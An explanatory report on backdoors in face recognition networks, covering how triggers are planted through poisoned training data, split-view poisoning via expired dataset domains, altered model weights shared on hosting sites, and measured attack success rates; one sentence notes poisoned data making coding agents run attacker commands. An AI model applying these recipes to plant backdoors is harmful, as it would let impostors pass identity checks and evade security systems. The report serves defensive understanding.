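# Backdoors in face recognition models built on public datasets and pretrained models

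## How does face recognition work, and what is a backdoor in it?

Face recognition software automatically matches a face in one image with a face in another. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to compare travellers with their passport photographs, and security services use it to follow a person from one street camera to the next. Modern systems use neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. Developers set these weights by training the network on example images. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the network. The network works normally on ordinary faces but makes an error chosen by the attacker when a particular pattern, object or person appears. Developers often train on public image collections and start from models that other people have published, so a backdoor can end up in a product even if its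 makers never dealt with the attacker.

### From photograph to decision

A face recognition system is a chain of programs. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in complete systems, describes a typical chain. First, a detector network takes the camera image, scaled to 640 by 640 pixels, and returns a box around each face (four numbers) and the positions of five landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth (ten numbers). An alignment step then uses simple geometry, with no network, to rotate and scale the face so that the eyes are always a third of the way down the picture and 30% and 70% of the way across.

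The next stage is the antispoofer, a network that takes a 224 by 224 pixel crop and classifies it as showing either a live person or a photograph or screen. Some systems omit it. In a thesis on backdoors in face recognition, Unnervik (2024) points out that a program for tagging holiday photos should recognise people in pictures, but an access gate that did so could be opened with a printed portrait.

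A face that passes goes to the feature extractor, which takes an aligned image of 112 by 112 pixels and returns an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that represents the face. At enrolment, the system stores this embedding in a database called the gallery. Later, it computes a new embedding from a camera image and compares it either with the entry for the person's claimed identity (verification) or with every entry in the gallery (identification).

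The comparison usually looks only at the directions in which the two lists of numbers point. For embeddings *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system declares a match if the cosine reaches a threshold that its operator set in advance.

Suppose an embedding had two numbers instead of 512. Anna enrols, and the gallery stores (3, 4), a vector of length 5. The next day, the extractor converts a new photo of her into (4, 3). The dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, and dividing by 5 × 5 gives 0.96, an angle of about 16°. Ben's face gives (12, −5), a vector of length 13. His dot product with Anna's entry is 36 − 20 = 16, and dividing by 5 × 13 gives 0.25, or about 76°. With a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to 60°, the system accepts Anna and rejects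 Ben. A backdoored extractor would give the same results for these photos. But when Ben wears the attacker's chosen sunglasses, it might return (5, 12), whose cosine with Anna's entry is 63/65, or 0.97. The matcher would compute this similarity correctly, but from a false embedding, so the system would accept Ben as Anna.

Some systems measure distance instead, and a small distance means the same person. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2(1 − cos), so the choice of measure doesn't affect the decision.

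Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. Le Roux and colleagues mostly call these errors "false acceptance" and "false rejection". Testers measure both rates over many pairs. Le Roux and colleagues, for example, got 7,168 same-person pairs and 2,088,960 different-person pairs from 2,048 face images of 256 people. One of their clean extractors rejected 5.8% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of one in a thousand, and 10.6% at one in ten thousand. Even at the lower false match rate, searching a gallery of ten thousand people returns about one wrong candidate on average.

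### Recognising people the network has never seen

The simplest recogniser is a classifier. Its final layer has one output for each person on a fixed list, and the system picks the person with the highest output. This is closed-set recognition, and it can only choose among people who were in the training data. A border gate has to recognise travellers who were not in that data, so it needs open-set recognition, in which the network computes an embedding of each face and the system compares the embeddings. Enrolling a new person then takes one photograph and no retraining.

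Open-set extractors are nevertheless trained as classifiers. During training, the extractor has an extra final layer that holds one vector, called a centre, for each person in the training set. Training moves the embeddings of a person's photographs towards that person's centre and away from the others. The developer then discards the layer and keeps the extractor. Ordinary classification training, which uses the softmax loss, changes the embeddings little once the correct centre scores clearly higher than the others. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) argue that the resulting embeddings separate the people in the training set but do not discriminate well enough for open-set use.

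Their remedy is a large-margin loss, a training objective that makes the task artificially harder. For a single image, the ArcFace loss can be written as

$$\ell=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k}e^{\,s\,[\cos\varphi_k-\cos(\theta+m)]}\Big)$$

and training minimises its average over a batch of images. Here θ is the angle between the image's embedding and the centre of the right person, and the angles φₖ lead to the centres of everybody else. The loss is small when the right person's score, *s* cos(θ + *m*), lies well above every rival score, *s* cos φₖ. The scale *s* is 64. The margin *m* is 0.5 radians, about 29°, and the loss adds it to the correct angle only.

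Suppose an image lies 30° from its own centre and 60° from the only rival centre. Without the margin, the two scores are 64 × 0.866 and 64 × 0.5, the loss is less than one ten-billionth, and the network has practically nothing left to learn from that image. The margin increases the first angle to 58.6° when the loss is calculated. This lowers the first score to 64 × 0.520 and raises the loss to about 0.24, so training keeps moving the image towards its centre.

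Deng and colleagues measured this effect in angles. On the training data, with vectors of fixed length and no margin, an image lay on average 50.5° from the center of its own person's embeddings, and the nearest other person's center was 59.2° from that center. ArcFace changed these figures to 38.5° and 65.8°. The gain was smaller on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set of people absent from the training data, where the first angle fell from 34.0° to 28.1° and the second rose by one degree to 66.6°. Most of the benefit for people outside the training data therefore comes from tighter clusters. Two related methods have much the same effect, but SphereFace multiplies the angle and CosFace subtracts from the cosine.

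Most early research on backdoors in face recognition attacked closed-set classifiers, probably because the standard method from general image classification was easy to apply to them. In that method, researchers add a pattern to some training images, give those images a false label, and measure how often the pattern later produces that label. This works directly on a face classifier with a fixed list of names. It fits open-set systems less well, because developers remove the layer that outputs the victim's name before the product ships, and the attacker usually cannot know who will enrol.

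In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found that closed-set attacks work in basic classification but perform poorly in open-set recognition. According to the paper's supplement, Voth (2025), models that had learned a backdoor as classifiers made so many errors on clean faces that people would be unlikely to deploy them, and the trigger worked well only at high false match rates. A 99% success rate against a closed-set classifier is therefore poor evidence that the attack would work on a border gate. However, attacks designed for open-set extractors have since succeeded, some by altering only the training data.

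### What counts as a backdoor

*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a backdoor as hidden functionality that a predetermined pattern activates in a network that otherwise performs well on public test data. A developer who measures a downloaded model's accuracy on a standard benchmark will therefore see nothing wrong, because the benchmark does not contain the pattern.

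That pattern is the trigger. It may be added to the image file, as a small patch in one corner of the face or a faint wave across all of it, or it may be something a person wears, such as a headband, a tattoo or sunglasses. A few backdoors need no such pattern. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) altered the weights of an extractor so that it erred on ordinary photographs of chosen people, whose own faces act as the trigger. In every case the backdoor is in the weights. Malicious code inside a downloaded model file is a different problem, which ordinary software inspection can address.

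Two other attacks can look the same as a backdoor to a guard watching the gate. One, the adversarial example, changes only the input. The attacker leaves the network untouched and searches, usually by numerical optimisation, for a pattern that misleads it. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites printed spectacle frames that let the wearer pass for somebody else. The design of those frames depends on the network's weaknesses. The designer of a backdoor can choose the trigger freely, even a pair of shop-bought glasses, because the network has learned to react to it.

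A presentation attack also does not change the network. The attacker shows the camera a printed photo, a video or a mask of the victim, hoping the antispoofer will accept it as a live face. This is the attack that fraudsters are known to use on a large scale. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including some with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Unlike a presentation attack, a backdoor trigger need not resemble the victim or anyone else.

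The boundaries of these definitions are not firm. NIST identifies a backdoor attack by control over both the training data and the later input, which excludes triggerless backdoors. Le Roux and colleagues tested a wearable mask pattern that gives all its wearers similar embeddings, even on a clean extractor. If an accomplice enrols while wearing the mask, the system will accept anyone who wears it later, as with a backdoor, but inspecting the model would reveal nothing because nobody has tampered with it.

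### What the attacker wants

In an open-set system, an attacker can use poisoned training to make the network place all faces wearing the trigger close together in their own region of the embedding space, whoever the wearer is, but cannot simply train it to output a victim's name. In an All-to-One attack, an accomplice with a legitimate reason to enrol does so while wearing the trigger, and anyone who wears it afterwards matches the accomplice's entry. The attack therefore requires both a backdoored model and an enrolment process that accepts someone wearing the trigger.

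A One-to-One attack lets one specific impostor pass as one specific victim. In Unnervik's illustration, a system that accepts distances below 0.25 tells Mrs Balk apart from Mr Atkinson until she appears with a checkerboard pattern, which moves her embedding next to his. The victim has enrolled normally and doesn't need to know about the attack, but the attacker must choose both people in advance. Le Roux and colleagues class this attack as closed-set, although Unnervik aimed to carry it out on extractors trained with margins and meant for open-set use.

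A Master Face attack would be worse than either. One face with the trigger matches many people who enrolled normally, so the attacker needs neither an accomplice nor a chosen victim. It is also much harder to achieve, because a large-margin loss spreads people's embeddings out in all directions, and it is hard for a single embedding to be close to many of them at once.

The remaining goal is to hide somebody. Zehavi and colleagues define it through a model *M̂* that returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For two different photographs *x*₁ and *x*₂ of the hidden person, the attacker wants

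$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat M(x_1,x_2)\big]\approx 0$$

while the results for everybody else stay as they were in the clean model. A watch list would then miss the person, and a network of street cameras could not link two sightings of them. The same authors also describe a backdoor that merges two people, so that photographs of either match photographs of the other. Hiding somebody produces false non-matches, whereas all the impersonation attacks produce false matches.

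Researchers report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the backdoor does what the attacker wanted. Le Roux and colleagues calculate it as the false match rate over pairs of different people, where both carry the trigger in All-to-One attacks and only one does in Master Face attacks. Like any false match rate, it depends on the threshold, and it means little without the same model's error rates on clean faces. For example, one of their extractors matched 99.4% of triggered pairs in a test of the full chain, but its training had collapsed and it matched almost everyone, with or without a trigger, which the first routine test would expose.

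### Shared data, shared models and the attacker's reach

Developers have good reasons to build on other people's work. Unnervik stresses how much computing training can take, citing large language models that needed more than a million processor-hours. This argument is weaker for face recognition, since Deng and colleagues trained their networks on four graphics processors. Labelled faces are harder to obtain. The larger training set behind ArcFace has 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, and few companies could collect that many themselves. Cleaning such a collection is also laborious. When Deng and colleagues checked the public MegaFace test set by hand, they found so many wrong labels that correcting them raised one model's identification score from 81% to 98%. They publicly released their refined data, code and trained models.

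Published models of this kind have excellent benchmark scores, and Zehavi and colleagues note that system builders have a strong incentive to take one, freeze most of its weights and retrain only the last layers on their own examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Backdoor Attacks and Their Defenses in Face Recognition* (2024) identifies the practice of outsourcing training and hosting to third parties as the opening for backdoors. Unnervik describes an ordinary case: one institution collects faces from the web and labels them automatically, a second trains a model on them and publishes it, and a third, which cannot see what happened at the first two, downloads the model, runs some performance tests and puts it into service.

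How much an attacker can do depends on which part of this chain they control. Some control only data. They can contribute altered images, with or without false labels, or replace the image at a web address that a dataset already lists (split-view poisoning), but an honest developer then trains the model with an unmodified loss. Others control the training and can change the loss, as Voth and colleagues did to make the model learn their open-set backdoor. Whoever publishes or hosts the finished model can edit its weights directly, without altering any training images. The data-only attacker has the least control over the result and leaves the most evidence, because the altered images remain in the dataset, where someone could find them. A company that has downloaded only the finished weights has no images to search and cannot rule out any of these three kinds of attack.

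## How can corrupted images or models enter the public supply?

Developers download public images and models from old websites, torrents and strangers' accounts on sharing sites. An attacker may be able to supply an altered file at each of these places, and could then put a backdoor in a face recognition model without breaking into the developer's computers.

### Photographs behind expired web addresses

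Because of copyright, privacy and storage costs, some face datasets are published as lists of web addresses instead of photographs. Each address is paired with the name of the person pictured there when the list was compiled, and users run a script to download the images from the original websites. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that this practice is unsafe because the picture at an address can change after the list is compiled. The paper calls an attack that exploits such changes "split-view poisoning".

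The attack takes little skill. Registrars lease domain names for a fee, and when a holder stops paying, anyone else can lease the name. Suppose a fan site hosted 40 photographs of an actor and then closed. The attacker leases its domain name and sets up a web server that returns pictures of their own choice at the 40 old addresses. The attacker cannot edit the list, which still gives the actor's name for each address. If the new pictures show other people in a certain pair of sunglasses, the developer's training set now contains 40 poison-label images. If they show the actor in those sunglasses, the labels are still correct and the poisoning is clean-label. The attacker can only target people whose pictures were on domains that are now available, but the list is public, so the attacker can search it for a suitable person before spending any money.

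Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets, three of them face datasets, someone could take over by buying expired domains. They looked up every domain in each dataset's list from two data centres, in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. In August they also checked whether a registrar was offering the name for sale, excluding names held by resellers. They took prices from Google Domains in July 2023. To find out what $1,000 would buy, they ranked the domains by images per dollar and worked down from the top.

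| Dataset (release) | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70%, or about 96,000 images | at least 0.17%, or 4,400 images | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51%, or about 4,500 images | at least 0.61%, or 610 images | at least 7 |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48%, or about 3,900 images | at least 0.32%, or 190 images | at least 15 |

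The image counts in the table are approximate because they are the percentages multiplied by rounded dataset sizes. FaceScrub covers 530 celebrities, so 610 images would average slightly more than one per celebrity, although in practice an attacker would get clusters of images from sites that had hosted many. For VGG Face, $1,000 buys less than a twentieth of the images on expired domains, presumably because the rest are scattered over many domains, each with its own fee.

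Older lists had a larger share of their images on expired domains, but new lists were also vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M, a general collection of captioned images, on the day of its release in August 2022. Enough domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to collect that someone could buy the domains hosting 0.1% of the images for $1,000.

An attacker who takes over an expired domain can poison a dataset only if people still download images from that domain. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, three that had hosted the most images and three at random, and logged requests from August 2022 onwards. To exclude web crawlers and other unrelated traffic, they counted an IP address as a download only if it met two conditions. It had to request at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the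 six, and at least half of its requests to those domains had to be for images in the dataset. For one general dataset, these conditions reduced 2,401 IP addresses a month to 64. The download figures in the table are therefore conservative, and they leave out anyone who fetched only part of a dataset or split the download across several machines. Even at three downloads a month, an attacker holding the VGG Face domains would have reached 36 downloads in a year. The researchers answered every request with an error message, so they did not poison any data.

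All these measurements date from 2022 and 2023, and domains have since expired and been registered by new owners. FaceScrub and PubFig also publish a checksum for each image that would reveal a replaced picture, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one implemented the check.

### Copies of a withdrawn dataset

Current research on face recognition mostly uses larger collections, which circulate as packed files of already cropped and aligned faces. *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) trained its models on MS1MV3 and WebFace42M. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a comparison of methods for disguising faces, used MS1MV2, Glint360K, WebFace42M and MegaFace. According to the survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), MS1MV3 has 5.1 million images of 93,000 people, Glint360K has 17 million of 360,000, and WebFace42M has 42 million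 of two million. Split-view poisoning doesn't work against a packed file because the file contains the images themselves, but the developer has to trust whoever packed it.

These collections are less independent than their names suggest. MS1MV2 and MS1MV3 are cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft published in 2016 with about 10 million web photographs of about 100,000 people. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) notes that Glint360K extends MS1MV2 and that part of WebFace42M's list of names came from MS-Celeb-1M. An altered photograph that got into MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 could therefore be in MS1MV2, MS1MV3 and Glint360K, all standard training sets today, unless a cleaning step removed it. The link to WebFace42M is weaker because it inherited names but not necessarily pictures. Even so, an automated comparison by Dai and colleagues flagged 88.6%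 of the people in MS1MV3 as also present in WebFace42M.

Microsoft took MS-Celeb-1M offline in 2019 after criticism that it contained people who had never agreed to be in it. Asked about the removal, the company told the Financial Times that "the research challenge is over", according to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020). Also in 2019, a group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version of the dataset, now known as MS1MV3, as training data for a competition. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found that people were still looking for the withdrawn data and building new datasets from it.

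In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found that Microsoft's withdrawn dataset was still available in 2021 from Academic Torrents and Archive.org. Its images were also still available in five derived datasets, and 20 GitHub repositories still offered models trained on it. In a 20% sample of the papers citing the dataset or its derivatives, they counted 54 from 2020 that had used the data. Microsoft's licence had prohibited redistributing the dataset or anything derived from it. Peng and colleagues were concerned with privacy and consent, but the withdrawal also created a security problem, because Microsoft no longer offers an official copy that developers could check a download against and has no reason to warn anyone about a corrupted copy.

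Private individuals now supply many of the copies. One on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets, is called "Prosopo Large Dataset". Its uploader describes it as MS1MV3, re-hosted for reproducibility, and as the training data for a face recognition system called Prosopo. In May 2026 the page showed 28 downloads in the previous month. Another user, gaunernst, offers two copies of the same dataset. *ms1mv3-recordio* is the dataset as downloaded from InsightFace, the open-source project that distributes it, and *ms1mv3-wds* is a version converted to a different file format in 100 pieces. Google Dataset Search lists copies of the older MS1MV2 on the data-sharing site Kaggle, and the documentation of a face recognition toolkit by yakhyo directs users to one of them.

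Nothing suggests that any of these uploaders has altered a picture, but a downloader has little to go on beyond the uploader's word. The Hugging Face copies all list the same totals, 5,179,510 images of 93,431 people, but an attacker could replace 500 faces without changing either number. Converting the files to a new format also changes every checksum of the packed data, even if nobody has tampered with the images. To verify such a copy, a developer would have to unpack it and compare it image by image with another copy, whose history may be no better known.

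A dataset's reputation for being clean is also little assurance that it is. The makers of WebFace42M said they had removed people who also appear in certain test sets, including IJB-C. Dai and colleagues used software to compare the 3,567 IJB-C subjects in their files with one face from each of the two million people in WebFace42M, and it flagged 510 subjects as still present. Human reviewers looked at 100 of these cases, could judge 58 and confirmed 40. From this, the researchers estimate that about 10% of the test subjects remained. WebFace42M's makers never released their cleaning code, so outsiders cannot find out what went wrong.

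The same audit found blank crops, solid blocks of colour and badly blurred pictures in WebFace42M. About one in thirty of the images used for the comparison had no discernible face. In MS1MV3, which others had already cleaned, the same image appeared under two identities. These faults are accidental and easy to spot. If blank images survive cleaning, a sharp, well-cropped face with an unusual pair of glasses probably can too.

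### Altered models under a plausible description

An attacker can also tamper with a finished model instead of the images. Zehavi and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public feature extractor, changes the weights of its last layer and uploads the result, claiming to have fine-tuned it for a specific task or for resistance to adversarial examples. The claim is believable because developers routinely retrain only the last layers. A user who compared the new file with the original would find changes only in the last layer, as expected from such fine-tuning. Users may also assume that such a limited change cannot add complicated hidden behaviour.

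Researchers hid ten celebrities, one at a time, from a face recognition model, using only some photographs of each target and no further training. The altered models failed to match two pictures of the hidden person in 97.0% to 98.3% of attempts, while accuracy on everyone else usually fell by less than 0.05%. Hiding all ten in a single model reduced the success rate for each by at most about one percentage point. Attackers unaware of each other could therefore plant separate backdoors in the same model as it passes from one account to the next.

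Face recognition models also spread through copies that other people upload. InsightFace publishes a package of detectors and extractors called buffalo_l. Its extractor is a 50-layer network trained on images of 600,000 people from the WebFace collection, and Dai and colleagues used it as their public baseline. Hugging Face's *Facial Recognition* collection has a copy of the package intended for Immich, a program for running a photo library on one's own server. A user called zzd1 has duplicated that copy as *buffalo_l*, so anyone who downloads it gets a copy of a copy. Another uploader, in *face detect gguf*, has converted the models to a new format for use with other software and added a comparison of the outputs before and after. This comparison can catch a faulty conversion but cannot rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored extractor returns nearly the same embeddings as a clean one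 for ordinary faces.

Licence terms do little to stop models from spreading far from their source. On its *Enterprise Face & Person AI* page, InsightFace offers its pretrained models free for non-commercial academic research only and asks companies to buy a licence, which at least gives buyers a supplier they can question. But Peng and colleagues found that 18 of 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M had licences permitting commercial use, although Microsoft had released the data for non-commercial research. A company that takes its extractor from such a repository may know only the publisher's account name.

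Some uploaders document their files better. Mowshon, in *LVFace ONNX Weights for Python*, mirrors four extractors from the Chinese technology company ByteDance. The page states that the mirror is unofficial, names the exact revision of ByteDance's repository from which the files came, and gives each file's size and SHA-256 checksum. The accompanying software verifies both before it loads a model. A user can therefore confirm that the mirror's files are identical to those ByteDance published. The checksums cannot show whether ByteDance's own training data were clean.

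### What the sharing sites check

Model-sharing sites have put real effort into security, but mostly against a different danger. Some model file formats can run a program on the user's computer when someone opens the file. The best known is pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and an attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or install other software. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page warns that models made with the Keras library can also contain layers that execute code.

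In July 2026 Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* listed scans for malware, dangerous pickle files, and accidentally published passwords and keys, along with scanners from two security companies. JFrog's scanner looks for code inside model files and analyses it for signs of malicious use, while Protect AI's Guardian scans the files in public repositories. Cisco has also announced that it will scan every public file uploaded to the site with an updated version of the ClamAV antivirus engine.

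Malware scans and safe file formats are not designed to find a backdoor in a model's weights. An altered extractor of the kind that Zehavi and colleagues built contains no additional code. It has the same layers and number of weights as the original, but some of the weights have different values. Antivirus software has no list of harmful values to search for, because a weight of 0.031 is not harmful by itself. The harm comes from how millions of weights respond together to a particular face or trigger. Saving a model in a format that can hold only numbers removes the danger of malicious code but leaves a backdoor intact. A clean scan result on a model page therefore suggests that the file is safe for the user's computer, but does not show whether the model contains a backdoor.

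Signing has a similar limit. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their changes with GPG, a widely used encryption program, and offers two-factor authentication to make accounts harder to steal. A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key made the change and that nobody has modified it since. A developer who already trusts that person and knows the key would therefore be able to tell if an outsider had put an altered extractor in a well-known project's repository. But in Zehavi and colleagues' scenario, the attacker uploads the model from their own account and can sign it with their own key.

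### Known cases

There is little evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack outside a laboratory. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset, and they checked two general image collections for signs of the attack they had described. They searched for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, a comparison of how the pictures looked found only one such domain with more than ten images. A reseller had bought it and returned an advertisement for every request. A stricter comparison, which detected any change to a file, found two more domains, but their owners had only let the registration lapse temporarily and re-encoded the pictures.

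The other collection, LAION-400M, was much harder to search. By August 2022, 183 million of its images had changed, across 4.2 million domains. The researchers inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing that looked malicious. This is reassuring about the largest changes, but the sample covers only roughly a thousandth of the affected domains, and a careful attacker would need only a few. The researchers report no such search of the three face datasets, although these had by far the highest shares of expired domains among the ten datasets.

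Zehavi, Unnervik, Voth, Le Roux and their colleagues themselves made the backdoored face recognition models they describe. Concern about the supply route has spread to other kinds of AI. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discussed how poisoned datasets and model files could make coding agents run an attacker's commands. A hijacked coding agent may leave behind unexpected programs or network connections. A backdoor in a face recogniser would leave much less evidence, since an impostor who walked through a gate would appear in the log as an ordinary successful match. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that there have been none.

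Many people, however, have altered photographs of themselves to protect their privacy before putting them online. Tools such as Fawkes and LowKey make faint changes to a user's pictures. If a company later collects these pictures and uses them to recognise the user, the changes should make the company's system fail on unaltered photographs of that person. People had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021. In this report's terms, the method is clean-label poisoning because the pictures still carry the right name, but it has no trigger.

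Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested how long the protection lasts. For each of 20 celebrities from FaceScrub, they altered all the pictures that a company could have collected and then tried to recognise the person in unaltered ones. Fawkes, released in July 2020, no longer worked against an extractor that appeared in March 2021. LowKey failed against an extractor that the researchers had adapted from a general image model published in the same month as LowKey. Without waiting for better extractors, a company could run the public tools on other faces and use the results to train its model to ignore the changes, or to detect altered pictures with nearly perfect accuracy. Users are at a disadvantage because they cannot change a picture once a company has copied it, while the company can keep switching to newer models.

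This finding does not mean that backdoor poisoning also wears off. Fawkes and LowKey compute their changes against existing extractors, and in the main experiments the altered pictures served only as reference images for an already trained extractor. In contrast, each new network trained on poisoned data can learn the trigger afresh.

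## How does poisoned training data plant a trigger, and how much is needed?

Ordinary training on poisoned images is enough to teach a network to connect a trigger with a chosen person. Researchers have done this with as few as five altered images, but the number needed depends heavily on the labels, the trigger and the kind of recogniser.

### How the trigger gets into the weights

The basic method is to add a fixed pattern to some of the training images and give those images a false label. It comes from *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. In the best-known example, a traffic-sign classifier read ordinary signs accurately but mistook a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed limit sign (described in Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*).

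Le Roux and colleagues express the recipe as a function that turns a clean image *x* with label *y* into a poisoned image *x*′ with label *y*′. In slightly rearranged form, it is

$$x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot\big[\alpha T+(1-\alpha)x\big],\qquad y'=A(y)$$

Here *T* is the trigger image, and the mask *M* is 1 at the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and α sets the trigger's opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (opaque). If a pixel of the face has brightness 200 and the trigger has 100 at that point, an opaque trigger gives 100, and a trigger with α = 0.3 gives 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 200 = 170. The function *A* changes the label to the target's name in poison-label attacks and leaves it unchanged in clean-label attacks, where the attacker alters only pictures of the target.

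Dao and colleagues write the attacker's aim as the sum of two losses, one for ordinary images with their correct labels and one for triggered images with the label that the attacker wants. An attacker who controls only data cannot change the developer's loss, but doesn't need to. If a share β of the training images is poisoned, the average loss that the developer minimises is already

$$L=(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\beta\,L_{\text{poisoned}}$$

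where each term on the right is the average over one group of images. Training lowers both.

Even when β is small, the poisoned term can make up most of the average loss, because mislabelled faces have a very high loss. Suppose Ben's photo has a patch in the corner and the label "Anna", and the network places it 35° from Ben's centre and 80° from Anna's. With the ArcFace settings described earlier, its loss is about 73, compared with 0.24 for the correctly labelled image in the earlier example, which was 30° from its own centre. If 5% of the images had a loss of 73 and the rest had a loss of 0.24, the poisoned images would contribute 94% of the average loss.

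A single rule, that a face with the patch belongs next to Anna's centre, reduces this loss for all the mislabelled pictures at once, whereas memorising would have to handle each one separately. The rule also doesn't increase the loss on clean images, because they have no patch. Dao and colleagues name two conditions that favour this shortcut: the mislabelled faces don't look like the target person, so their natural features don't help, and the pattern is the same in every poisoned image. Consistent with this, when Le Roux and colleagues trained extractors from scratch, triggered faces typically began to match sooner than the faces of ordinary people in the training set.

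Face recognition was an early target. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an insider who could add a few images to a company's training set but knew nothing about the model or the other images. They attacked two open-source face recognition systems trained on about 600,000 images. Around 50 poisoned images were enough for a pattern such as a pair of glasses to make the systems identify someone as the target in more than 90% of attempts. Five were enough when the trigger was one particular image instead of a pattern that anybody could wear. The pattern attack also worked with real reading glasses. All of these attacks were closed-set, meaning that the systems could only choose among people in the training set.

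### From people in the training set to strangers

Voth and colleagues planted an All-to-One backdoor in open-set extractors by changing both the training loss and the data. Le Roux and colleagues later tested whether altered images alone could plant a backdoor. They trained five extractor architectures for 120 passes through MS1MV2, a dataset of 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. They then trained copies of these clean extractors for 70 more passes on poisoned data, without changing the large-margin loss.

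One trigger was an opaque 15-by-15-pixel patch of random colours in the bottom right corner of the face, covering less than 2% of the image. Another was a faint wave across the whole face, with α = 0.3. The poison rate was 5% for poison-label attacks and 30% for clean-label ones. The researchers measured success on pairs of different people from seven standard test sets. The trigger was on both faces for All-to-One attacks and on one face for Master Face attacks. The ranges below run from the worst to the best of the seven test sets.

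| Extractor (training loss) | Poison-label, patch or wave | Clean-label, patch | Clean-label, wave | Highest Master Face result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNetV2 (SphereFace) | 100% | 0.5–7.3% | 9.4–33.9% | 15.2% |
| IRSE50 (ArcFace) | 100% | 1.6–13.7% | 36.4–59.6% | 1.5% |
| MobileFaceNet (CosFace) | 100% | 0.1–3.5% | 24.9–61.9% | 4.7% |
| ResNet50 (CosFace) | 100% | 0.1–2.5% | 6.0–22.8% | 3.8% |
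| RobFaceNet (ArcFace) | 100% | 0.3–6.0% | 44.1–83.8% | 6.3% |

The poison-label attack also works on people who were not in the training set. At a poison rate of 5%, about 290,000 patched images of people from across the dataset are labelled as the same person. These images differ in age, pose and lighting, and only the patch is common to all of them. To bring their embeddings close to one centre, the extractor has to learn to give the patch more weight than the features that normally distinguish faces. This behaviour is stored in the extractor's weights, so it remains after the final layer is removed and applies to new faces too.

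Routine accuracy tests would hardly reveal the change. On the IJB-B test set, the clean ResNet50 extractor rejected 5.8% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of one in a thousand, and the copy with the patch backdoor rejected 5.4%. MobileFaceNet's rejections rose from 15.3% to 20.1% at a false match rate of one in ten thousand. But they also rose to 19.8% in the clean-label run with the patch, which failed to plant a backdoor, so the additional training probably caused the loss of accuracy.

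Le Roux and colleagues report two failed runs, in which the extractor no longer worked properly on clean faces. Both used the patch, one in the clean-label run on IRSE50 and the other in a Master Face run on GhostFaceNetV2. In the IRSE50 run, rejections at a false match rate of one in a thousand rose from 4.7% to 25.6%, which a developer would notice. Another IRSE50 run, with the wave, has a published accuracy of only 64% on Labeled Faces in the Wild but a normal error rate on IJB-B, so at least one of these entries is probably wrong.

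The size and position of the trigger also affect how easily a backdoor can be planted. In *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, Unnervik, Shahreza and colleagues (2024) planted One-to-One backdoors in networks trained with ArcFace. A large checkerboard worked better than a small white square around a black pixel, which was difficult to train. A trigger over the middle of the face hides features that the network needs for recognition, but areas outside the face tend to be harder to poison.

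### Why no face matched everybody

The highest success rate for a Master Face attack was 15.2%, on a single test set. The extractor with that result reached only 0.9% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, and its clean version had the highest error rate of the five extractors on IJB-B.

Once a large-margin loss has made the embeddings of different people nearly perpendicular, geometry limits how many of them a single face can match. If *g*₁, …, *g*ₖ are exactly perpendicular, any embedding *e* satisfies

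$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2(e,g_i)\le 1$$

If a match requires a cosine of at least *c*, then the number of these people *e* can match is at most 1/*c*², which is four at a threshold of 0.5 and eleven at 0.3. Real embeddings are not exactly perpendicular, so the true limit is higher, but one point still cannot be close to most of a large gallery.

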